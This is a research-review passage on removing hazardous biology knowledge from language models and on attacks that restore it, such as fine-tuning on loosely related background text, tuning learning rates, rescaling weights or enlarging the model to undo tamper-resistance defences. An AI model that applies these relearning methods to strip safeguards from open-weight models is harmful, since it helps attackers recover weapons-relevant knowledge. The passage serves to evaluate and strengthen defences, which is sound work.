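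The researchers picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related topics and used a GPT model to write general background paragraphs from those articles. None of this text directly answered a test question. They fine-tuned the treated models on it, then asked them 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10.

The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent reduced this to 1.27, and fine-tuning on the background text raised it to 6.2. Hu and colleagues tested five removal methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. Scores ranged from 1.06 to 2.19 after removal and from 4.97 to 6.2 after relearning. The original Llama 3 8B scored 3.69, and the relearned models scored between 3.03 and 4.0.

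Some relearned models scored higher than the original, but they did not necessarily contain more knowledge. The original refused to answer some questions fully, and fine-tuning probably also weakened this tendency. GPT-4's grades are a rough measure too, because an answer can be relevant and fluent but wrong. Still, the increases are too large and consistent for these factors to account for them.

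In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then used a removal method until the model no longer produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model became more likely to continue with "Mark", although that name appeared nowhere in the new training text. After 17 steps of relearning, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, but never if it had occurred only once. This suggests that common removal methods make each word of a hazardous passage less probable but leave the associations between words in place, so restoring one part helps to restore the rest.

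The attack has limits. In the experiment with names, fine-tuning on gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of tests, so the relearning text has to be at least loosely related to the target. In other tests, recovery became harder the longer the removal method had run. Models treated with RMU relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions but not how to complete sentences, and relearning was much more effective when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

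### Ten defences at different learning rates

Several newer defences aim to withstand further training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared ten published defences, including RMU, NPO and some of these newer ones. They trained each treated model on WMDP biology material at five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on the benchmark. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A developer who tests only one rate can easily conclude that a defence is strong when the rate was unsuitable.

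The table shows results for four of the defences and for an untreated Llama 3.1 8B. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text, and TAR trains the model against simulated tampering.

| Defence | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after 510 steps at the lowest rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 46 |
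| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |
| None | 48.2% | passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |

All ten defences failed at the highest rate, after 20 to 126 steps. Deep Ignorance, which filters hazardous text out of the pretraining data, lasted longest. TAR shows most clearly why the choice of rate matters. It lasted about 66 steps at the highest rate, but at the lowest, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points in 510 steps. A tester who used only the lowest rate might have called the defence close to perfect.

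The untreated model began at 48.2% and also improved with training, so part of the gain in every row is ordinary learning. Because the training material contained the target knowledge, the experiment does not meet Łucki and colleagues' criterion and cannot prove that the knowledge was hidden in the weights. It measures how much training is needed to relearn the knowledge. The best defence other than filtering increased this from 10 steps to 66.

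Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence that alters the weights so that the model's answers stay the same but further training makes it break down. At sufficient strength, it withstood every learning rate they tried. However, they prove that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it by enlarging the model. On a small model, this took about four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the strength of the defence. They conclude that methods which only slow down training can prevent accidents and deter people with little computing power, but offer little protection against a well-resourced adversary. Their defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

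### Durability as a cost to the attacker

A claim that removal is durable needs a number attached to it, since enough training will overcome any of these defences. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use recovery time, the number of training steps that an attack needs to bring a model's error on the hazardous task down to a chosen level. For a whole family of attacks, what counts is the fastest:

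$$\tau(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}}\; \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \lambda\,\}$$

Here 𝒜 is the family of attacks, θ is the released weights, and θ_t is the weights after t steps of attack A. L is the error on the hazardous task, and λ is the level at which the attack counts as a success. By the same logic, TAR's recovery time in the table is more than 510 steps if the family contains only the lowest learning rate, and at most about 66 if it contains all five. A durability figure means little unless the developer states which attacks it covers.

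The family should include anything an attacker can do before training starts. The same paper describes a way of rescaling weights that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged but speeds up relearning. In a short attack, it largely erased the advantage of the filtered Deep Ignorance model. The paper also shows that the absence of information does not guarantee durability. In an artificial example, the part of the model that matters contains no information about the answers, yet the model learns them in a single training step. Deeb and Roger's definition could therefore hold for a model that relearns very quickly.

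Researchers measure resistance to recovery in different units. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), 60 examples were enough to lower NPO's score for effective removal on Zephyr-7B from 0.74 to 0.37. Casper and colleagues, who count mostly in steps, conclude from their reading of the literature that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can undo current removal methods. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps.

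Defences look weaker when measured in money rather than steps. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence could require a hundred times as many steps and still be cheap to defeat.

The training data may be the more serious obstacle, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how serious it is. An attacker can rent more computing power without understanding any biology, but collecting a large amount of specialist text and judging which parts are correct requires some of the expertise that the attacker hoped to get from the model. A defence that forces attackers to do this would exclude more of them than one that only lengthens training. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that common removal methods do not, since a small amount of public background text was enough to recover the removed knowledge.

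### Why open weights make durability decisive

A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Ending official distribution would not have affected the copies already on other people's computers.

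Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that comes with it. That leaves only the protection the developer built into the weights, and users can alter the weights too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes relearning as the most practically relevant threat to such models. Protection also has to last as long as copies of the model do, which exposes it to attacks nobody had thought of when the developer released the model.

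Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Without such tests, a developer may not notice that a safeguard is superficial until the model has been released and can't be recalled.

### Removing the head start

Supporters of durable removal accept that it is impossible in principle, because anyone with the weights and the right documents can teach the model the missing subject. Łucki and colleagues call relearning through further training unavoidable, and Casper and colleagues think that safeguards can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

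Łucki and colleagues were troubled by how disproportionately fast their treated models recovered. A model that relearns a subject from a handful of examples is drawing on knowledge it already had, and removal should eliminate this head start. Suppose a model never trained on the subject would need 1,000 training steps to reach a certain score, and a treated model needs 50. The treated model has kept 95% of its head start, even if both models scored the same before this training.

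The treated model therefore has to match the reference model only in how much training it needs to acquire the hazardous knowledge, and it may need more. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made a small model need over 20 times as much text to acquire it as filtering alone did. A supporter of durable removal would welcome that result, although a model that is unusually bad at learning medicine differs from one that never studied it.

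Removing the head start does most to stop people who lack expertise. A state weapons programme would have the resources to retrain the model, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, but it would also have its own scientists and need the model's help less. A capable person who retrains an open-weight model and publishes the result is a more difficult problem. Making retraining harder reduces the number of people who could do this, but a single published model would give everyone else the knowledge without their having to retrain anything.

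An attacker can also put relevant documents in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Removal might make such documents less useful, since human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

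## What a model that never saw the material would still know

Making a model match the reference model protects people only if the reference model is safe. That depends on which documents the developer leaves out of its training data and how much a model can work out from the rest.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems. Untraining cancels the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole body of knowledge that those examples represent. This mirrors the standard distinction in machine learning between training, which reduces a model's error on a fixed set of examples, and learning, which reduces its error on everything of the same kind, including examples it has never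 seen.

Each problem has its own reference model. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. A removal method U achieves untraining if

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

and it achieves unlearning if

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}}), \qquad S \subseteq S_{\text{full}}$$

where S_full contains every example in the training data that conveys the knowledge in question. The symbol ≈ means that the models on either side are indistinguishable, for instance by the (ε, δ) definition. The removal method starts from the same forget set in both cases. To achieve unlearning, it must generalise from that sample to documents that nobody has identified. In practice, the two goals coincide only when the forget set already includes everything relevant.

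Triantafillou and colleagues classify deletion requests under privacy law as untraining and the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning. Yoon and colleagues agree that the two problems differ, but would keep the word "unlearning" for what Triantafillou's group calls untraining.

Suppose 1,000 training documents teach a fact that would help someone make a weapon, and the developer has found 50 of them. A test includes a four-option question about the fact. The percentages below are illustrative.

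| Model | Relevant documents in its training data | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 90% |
| Reference model for untraining | 950 | 89% |
| Reference model for unlearning | 0 | 25% or more |

A perfectly untrained model behaves like one trained only on the other 950 documents, so it can still give the fact. On these figures, untraining is complete when the model's chance of answering correctly has fallen by one percentage point.

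Untraining does so little here because no single document matters much. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the right answer y_i for example x_i. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. A postcode that appears in only one record scores high, while a document that repeats the content of 999 others scores close to zero. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if every document in the forget set scores near zero, leaving the model unchanged would be a good solution to untraining.

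The forget set may not come from the training data. Researchers usually work on models that somebody else pretrained, and often cannot check which documents were included. If none of the forget set was in the training data, D without S is D, and the reference model for untraining is the original model with all its hazardous knowledge.

This is why a treated model can pass a membership inference test and remain dangerous. If the 50 documents have been removed perfectly, a tester who looks for signs of them should do no better than chance, because the model is just like one that never saw them. That result is correct, but it covers only those 50 documents, and the model can still have learned the dangerous fact from the 950 others that contain it. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a tester could run membership inference on other documents about the subject, and that success would show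 that the model had trained on some of them. Asking the model about the fact is a more direct check, since membership inference can also miss documents that left no individual trace in the model.

The same ambiguity affects how researchers judge removal methods. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stop producing the sentence they were meant to forget but still produce paraphrases of it, because some of the probability the sentence loses moves to those paraphrases. This might be acceptable if the aim was to cancel the influence of one copyrighted sentence, but it is a failure for hazardous knowledge, because a paraphrased instruction is as useful as the original.

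### When the developer finds only part of the data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured what happens when a forget set is incomplete. They worked with image classifiers and manipulated 1% of the training images in most of their experiments. In one version, they added a small white pattern to each of these images and labelled them all as the same class, so that the trained model would assign any image with the pattern to that class. They then assumed that the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images, and retrained the model from scratch without those.

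Retraining failed to remove the effect even when the developer had found 80% of the manipulated images. In a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of the original 500 manipulated images would remain. Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining without the identified data is no longer a gold standard in this situation, because the model still learns the effect from the manipulated images that remain. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also gives 80% as the point below which existing methods degrade rapidly.

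An attacker designs this kind of manipulation so that a model will learn it from few examples, whereas a fact about virology may need more repetition, so the 80% figure does not apply to hazardous knowledge. The reason for the failure still applies, and the developer is probably in a worse position, because the forget sets for WMDP are samples from whole fields and nobody knows what share of the relevant documents they contain.

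An unlearning method can sometimes remove the effect of more data than it is given. When Goel and colleagues gave Selective Synaptic Dampening only 10% of the manipulated images, it removed the effect of the white pattern. However, it also significantly reduced the classifier's overall accuracy, and it failed completely in a different test where the researchers swapped half the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

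Language models may show the same effect. Triantafillou and colleagues mention research suggesting that a model made to unlearn the steps for theft may also unlearn the steps for making a bomb. The proposed explanation is that harmful answers resemble one another inside the model. If this is right, unlearning may only have made the model less inclined to give harmful answers in general, which would be closer to refusal training than to a loss of knowledge about explosives.

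### Which documents should the reference model never have seen?

The 950 remaining documents are a reason to reject one reference model, but not to reject indistinguishability as the criterion. Triantafillou and colleagues keep that criterion and change only the reference model. Under their definition, a developer would compare the treated model with one trained on none of the 1,000 documents, and a treated model that still knew the fact from the other 950 would fail.

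Developers may be unable in practice to specify which documents belong in the full set, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. For example, fifty papers about one virus could represent that virus, its family or all of virology. Each interpretation gives a different reference model, and a treated model can match only one of them.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that even a single passage of text is hard to exclude completely. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch on the rest. This gave them the reference model, which developers of large models can rarely afford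 to build.

The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Some passages had near-duplicates that remained because the deletion removed only exact copies. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. How much the reference model could reproduce therefore depended heavily on how they defined "the same text".

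The 40% includes passages that are trivial to predict, so it overstates how much distinctive material survived. But a test for identical wording misses facts that survive in different words, and those matter more for biosecurity. A textbook, a lecture transcript and a forum post can teach the same laboratory technique without sharing a sentence, so a filter that searches for text matching one of them will miss the others.

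A developer could instead train a classifier to recognise hazardous subject matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports filtering as the safer option at present but concedes that classifiers are hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. A paragraph on how a pathogen infects cells might help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Whether it belongs in the full set depends on who reads it, but the classifier's only input is the text.

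Triantafillou and colleagues also limit their definition to cases where removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful comparison. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection, the ability to find the boundaries of objects in an image. A vision model learns edge detection from many different images, so no natural subset of them accounts for it.

This exclusion removes much of what matters for weapons. A model could learn from almost any scientific writing how to plan an experiment, work out why it failed and adapt a published method, so even the repaired definition gives a developer no agreed reference model for these skills. The definition works best for specific facts that appear in a limited number of recognisable documents.

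### Rebuilding dangerous knowledge from harmless parts

Some researchers doubt that indistinguishability or durable removal would be enough, even if a developer could achieve it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, separate two aims that papers on unlearning often combine. Removal, as they use the term, takes particular data out of training or approximates the effect of doing so. Output suppression makes unwanted content less likely to appear in a model's answers, by modifying the model or adding filters around it. They argue that each leaves a gap that the other does not reliably fill.

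Suppression leaves the information in the model, where it may still surface or influence other answers. Removal can also fall short, because a model generalises beyond its training data and may produce something very like material that was not in it. An extended version of the paper illustrates this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw him because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

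CommonCanvas is in effect a reference model, since its makers kept the unwanted material out from the start, yet it still produced the unwanted output. This is an easy case because the photographs showed the character directly. Cooper and colleagues think dangerous knowledge can also arise indirectly, from information that is harmless in itself. They say a person could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high school chemistry, but that a formula alone is not enough to produce the molecule. Removing all of high school chemistry would prevent this but ruin the model for a huge number of legitimate users.

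Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. They describe knowledge, such as a single fact, as fairly localised, while a capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A developer might remove every description of a particular software exploit and find that the model can reconstruct it from basic programming concepts. The model might also find another way to the same end, such as a different method of making a substance after the usual one has been removed.

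Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks by how hard it is to trace the target to particular training data. Individual records are the easiest to trace, followed by general knowledge that many documents share. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder, and abilities that emerge when a model combines language understanding with reasoning are the hardest. Privacy requests are at the easy end of this scale and preventing help with weapons is at the hard end, so Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most promising use of unlearning.

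They also warn against removing more knowledge to prevent recombination. A model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may be unable to recognise and avoid them when it writes code. A developer who widens the forget set could therefore make the model less safe in other ways.

Recombination makes durable removal harder to achieve, but it casts doubt on whether indistinguishability is the right goal at all. A supporter of durable removal can agree that a model has failed if an attacker gets a working exploit out of it, however the model arrived at the exploit. Under indistinguishability, if the reference model can also reconstruct the exploit, a treated model that does so has matched it perfectly. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence, but it cannot satisfy someone who wants to prevent the attack.

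It is unclear how often models can do this. Barez and colleagues mostly give hypothetical examples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides experimental evidence that models can infer facts that are not stated in their training data. In five tasks, language models had to piece together a hidden fact from evidence scattered across many training documents. One model identified an unnamed city as Paris, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could state the underlying function.

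These experiments show that removing every explicit statement of a fact doesn't always stop a model from learning it. They don't show that a model could reconstruct a weapons protocol, which has many more parts than a coin's bias and may depend on details that cannot be deduced. Some hazardous knowledge comes only from recorded experiments, while some follows from principles that any competent student learns. A reference model is likely to be safer when the knowledge is of the first kind, which may be more common in biology than in cybersecurity, where an exploit often follows from how a program works.

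### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can also reintroduce the removed knowledge through the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning". They argue that even exact retraining cannot prevent it, because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to perform a new task from a description in its prompt.

Their example is a small system of definitions. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, while an animal that is big, striped and gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that the model can't reason about tigers. The model must still keep the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. If a user writes in the prompt that an animal is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers without ever having seen the word "tiger".

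In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the treated one and X̂ the questions that depend on the removed knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues claim that a suitable prompt can bring about

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

so that the treated model answers roughly as the original did. They support this with reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and the claim has two conditions. The model must have kept the component concepts, and the user must be able to describe how they fit together.

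The argument covers only cases where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, and it explicitly excludes privacy. Someone who types a person's postcode into a prompt already has it, so they learn nothing when the model repeats it. A partial description of a weapon is different because the model may respond with reasoning that the user could not have done themselves.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter prompts and answers for as long as a model is in use. They do not expect filters to catch everything either, since whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and a user may split a dangerous request into parts that each look innocent. Cooper and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to treat unlearning as one of several tools, and to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than whether the result was perfect.

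### Why removal may still help

The trick in the tiger example works only if the user already knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat. A real attacker would likewise have to know which piece of knowledge was missing and then find it, and both requirements favour the defender. An expert could probably meet them, but a novice might not realise that anything was missing.

Cooper and colleagues allow that removal could make unsafe answers less likely, although it cannot rule them out. They object to treating a lower probability as a guarantee. A supporter of removal can accept that objection, since the case for durable removal already rests on making attacks harder.

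Research on filtering somewhat supports this reply. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* estimates that a developer could further train a filtered model on dual-use content at reasonable cost, but that this would remain "quite expensive for an adversary". *Deep Ignorance* (2025) hypothesises that filtering can protect robustly against behaviour that requires precise scientific knowledge, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity.

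The reply is weaker when the user already has the dangerous document but cannot understand it. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone with a recipe for a toxic molecule who asks the model to explain the difficult parts. Removing the recipe from the training data would not prevent this, because the explanation draws on ordinary chemistry. They also describe a user who needs only one more detail, such as how a single reaction works, a detail the model would have no reason to treat as dangerous. In both cases the risk depends on what the user knows as well as on the model.

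A search tool would weaken the protection further. Shumailov and colleagues count anything a model can retrieve as knowledge available to it, along with its parameters and prompt. If the model can search for documents, a novice no longer has to find the missing piece, and the protection depends on whether the model can tell good sources from bad ones in a subject it was never taught.

A company that serves a model through its own interface can respond by restricting searches and filtering answers. Users of an open-weight model can avoid both measures, so most of the available protection may come from the extra skill and effort they need once the knowledge has been removed.

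## Whether matching a never-trained model makes removal durable

Suppose a developer has chosen a reference model it considers safe enough. Whether a treated model that matches it will stay safe under attack depends on whether the weights match or only the answers. Models with matching weights respond alike to further training, but models that only give matching answers can relearn at very different speeds.

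### When the weights match

The limit that the (ε, δ) definition places on attacks also covers relearning, because relearning is something an attacker does to a model's weights. An attack A involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, but the limit holds for each set of choices and therefore for their average:

$$\Pr[\tau_A(U) \le t] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\tau_A(R) \le t] + \delta$$

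where U is the treated model, R is the reference model and τ_A is the number of training steps the attack needs to reach its target score.

The definition also contains the same inequality with the two models exchanged, so a treated model cannot be much harder to retrain than the reference model. If an attack succeeds within 100 steps on 95% of reference models and ε is 0.1, it must succeed within 100 steps on at least 86% of treated models. Weight-level indistinguishability therefore makes hazardous knowledge about as hard to restore in a treated model as it is to teach to a model that never saw it.

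### When only the answers match

Matching a never-trained model's outputs does not guarantee durable removal, because different weights can produce the same answers, and an attacker who trains the model changes its weights.

A model with only two weights can show this. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it counts as knowing a fact when ab = 1. The original model has a = 0.2 and b = 5. A removal method sets a to 0 and leaves b at 5. The reference model, which never learned the fact, has a = 0 and b = 0.1. The edited model and the reference model both output zero for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

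An attacker then trains each model on the input 1, using the loss ½(ab − 1)². When a is zero, the gradient is −b for a and zero for b. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore raises a to 0.01b and the product to 0.01b². The product is now 0.25 in the treated model, a quarter of the way back, and 0.0001 in the reference model, so the treated model has moved 2,500 times as far.

Matching the reference model's answers protects against people who can only send prompts. They learn only from the answers, so they can't get more out of the treated model than out of the reference. But the answers must match on all prompts, including the strange ones that an automated search would find, and evaluators can test only a sample.

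Durability and output-level indistinguishability can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Durable | Not durable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers match the reference model** | A model retrained from scratch without the material, provided that the subject is costly to learn | The original model, fine-tuned to copy a never-trained model's answers |
| **Answers do not match** | A model trained against the subject throughout pretraining | A model that writes gibberish after gradient ascent, until a little fine-tuning restores the knowledge |

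### Copying the answers of a never-trained model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested output matching directly, using models small enough that they could afford to train true reference models. In one experiment the unwanted subject was Korean. The original model, with 100 million parameters, learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the reference model learned from the English alone. In the other experiment, models with 300 million parameters were to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. (The paper uses "reference model" for the original and "oracle" for the model that never saw the material.)

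The researchers then trained the original to copy the reference model through distillation, in which a student model learns to give the same probabilities as a teacher. The loss for each next token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v and q(v) is the student's. It is zero only if the two agree on every token. The training text included both the wanted and the unwanted material, so the student learned to respond to Korean like a model that had never studied it. A second student, which began with random weights, learned from the same teacher. The divergence approached zero for both.

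Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the reference model on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and judged each model by the one at which it relearned the most. The student that began as the original model relearned much faster than the reference at every learning rate. The one that began with random weights relearned at almost the same speed as the reference.

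Both students had copied the same teacher almost perfectly, so the difference probably came from what remained in the first student's weights, like the leftover b in the two-weight example. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on output matching to make removal durable. However, Korean made up half of the original model's training data, while hazardous biology is a small part of a real corpus and overlaps with subjects the developer wants to keep. The divergence was also averaged over ordinary text, so the students may have responded differently to unusual prompts. But developers of large models usually have no reference model to copy, and their output matches are likely to be worse than this one.

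### What the hidden layers keep

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain mathematically how knowledge can be hidden in a language model. The model's last layer multiplies the activations R by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which do not change if every score rises by the same amount.

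Now suppose that information about a sensitive answer moves the activations along some direction v. If that movement adds nearly the same amount to every token's score, it has almost no effect on the output. Let κ measure how far the added amounts are from being equal. Under certain assumptions about noise, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \kappa^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

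I is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. S is the sensitive answer, Z is the token the model outputs and C is the text so far. μ_S is the average position along v for each possible answer, and τ² is the variance of the noise around it. N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when the distribution is normal.

For example, if μ_S is normally distributed with a variance of 15 and τ² is 1, the activations carry at least 2 bits about the answer, enough to pick one of four equally likely options. If κ is 0.01, the output carries at most about 0.002 bits. A removal method can reduce the information in the output to zero by changing only the last layer, which leaves the information in the activations unchanged.

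The theorem shows that such a gap is possible, but not that any particular model has one. The first bound also counts information that comes from the prompt. For example, a question about where a named author was born has only one correct answer, so activations that encode only the question carry information about the answer, even in a model that never learned it.

The experiments are better evidence of stored knowledge. For each layer of a treated model, the researchers trained a small decoder on part of the forget set to produce answers from that layer's activations, then tested it on the rest. A correct answer to a new question probably came from the model, unless the training questions made it easier to guess. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders recovered substantial information that no longer appeared in the models' outputs.

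One question from MUSE's collection of news articles asked when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The correct answer was 2005. A model treated with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder reading one of its last layers produced 2005.

The results also weaken earlier evidence for RMU. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read WMDP answers from the activations of a model treated with RMU, and the classifiers did little better than chance. But decoders that could write free text revealed severe leakage after RMU, so the classifiers' failure does not show that the knowledge was gone.

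Reisizadeh and colleagues propose Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which trains decoders at several layers to recover the sensitive information while training the model to defeat them. After a relearning attack on the news articles, models treated with PARS reproduced 61% less of the original wording than those treated with SAM, an existing method designed to resist relearning. On questions about the facts in the articles, recovery was only 19% lower. The second figure matters more for biosecurity because an attacker needs the facts, not the exact text.

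Activations with no trace of the knowledge would not guarantee durability either. In the two-weight example, the value between the two multiplications is zero in both models because a is zero. A decoder reading this value would detect nothing in the treated model, but that model would still relearn 2,500 times as fast as the never-trained one at the first step.

### Distilling into damaged weights

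If leftover structure in the weights speeds up relearning, a developer could discard the weights and keep only the behaviour. Lee and colleagues tried this without a reference model. They applied an ordinary removal method to the original model, then distilled the result into a student model with random initial weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that the teacher no longer expresses is unlikely to reach it.

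The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, one teacher was treated with MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on unwanted material. It scored 80% on the operations to be kept and 1.3% on those to be removed. A teacher treated with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less.

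These students did not need to resemble the reference model for removal to be durable. A student that copies a MaxEnt teacher learns to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject, unlike a model that was never trained on it. The durability comes from the student's fresh weights, not from its answers matching the reference model's.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which stands for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

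1. Apply a removal method such as MaxEnt or RMU to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs until it has recovered its general abilities.

The second step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

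where θ stands for the weights and N for random values like those used to initialise a new model. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the teacher's weights to discard, and β scales the noise. When α is 0 the copy is intact, and when α and β are both 1 it is a completely new model. In between, the developer can choose how much computation to spend on durability.

In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, raising α made models harder to retrain, but they also needed more distillation to repair. The amount of noise mattered less. Shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work, so the main requirement seems to be damage throughout the network. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data,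 whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The saving in labelling may be more useful than the saving in computation, since even 60% of the cost of retraining a frontier model is expensive.

The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters, and attacked it with seven kinds of relearning. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, whichever removal method was applied first. However, the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and UNDO's trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability was not clearly better than that of rival methods.

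The researchers suspect that they distilled too little. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to train Gemma, compared with 20% to 35% in the smaller experiments at an α of 0.6. With so little distillation, they could set α no higher than 0.25. The MMLU score fell from 55% to 37% at an α of 0.35, and to 25%, which is chance, at 0.6. They expect AI companies to avoid this problem because they have more computing power and the original training data. The explanation is plausible, but the WMDP experiments do not test it, so the 60% to 80% figure applies only to small models and easily separated subjects.

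### How long a filtered model holds out

In both the derivation and UNDO's best result, durability depends on how hard it is to teach the material to a model that was never trained on it. *Deep Ignorance* reports the largest published test of this in biology. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on data without material related to biological threats.

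Their filter could work in two stages. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. The filter kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus. It sent the rest to a small classifier trained to separate threat-related biology from other text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

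In pretraining, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. They compared a strict and a milder filter in a shorter final phase of training on selected higher-quality text. The strict filter again removed everything flagged, while the milder one let the classifier return some documents, which reduced removals from 9.4% to 5.0%. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

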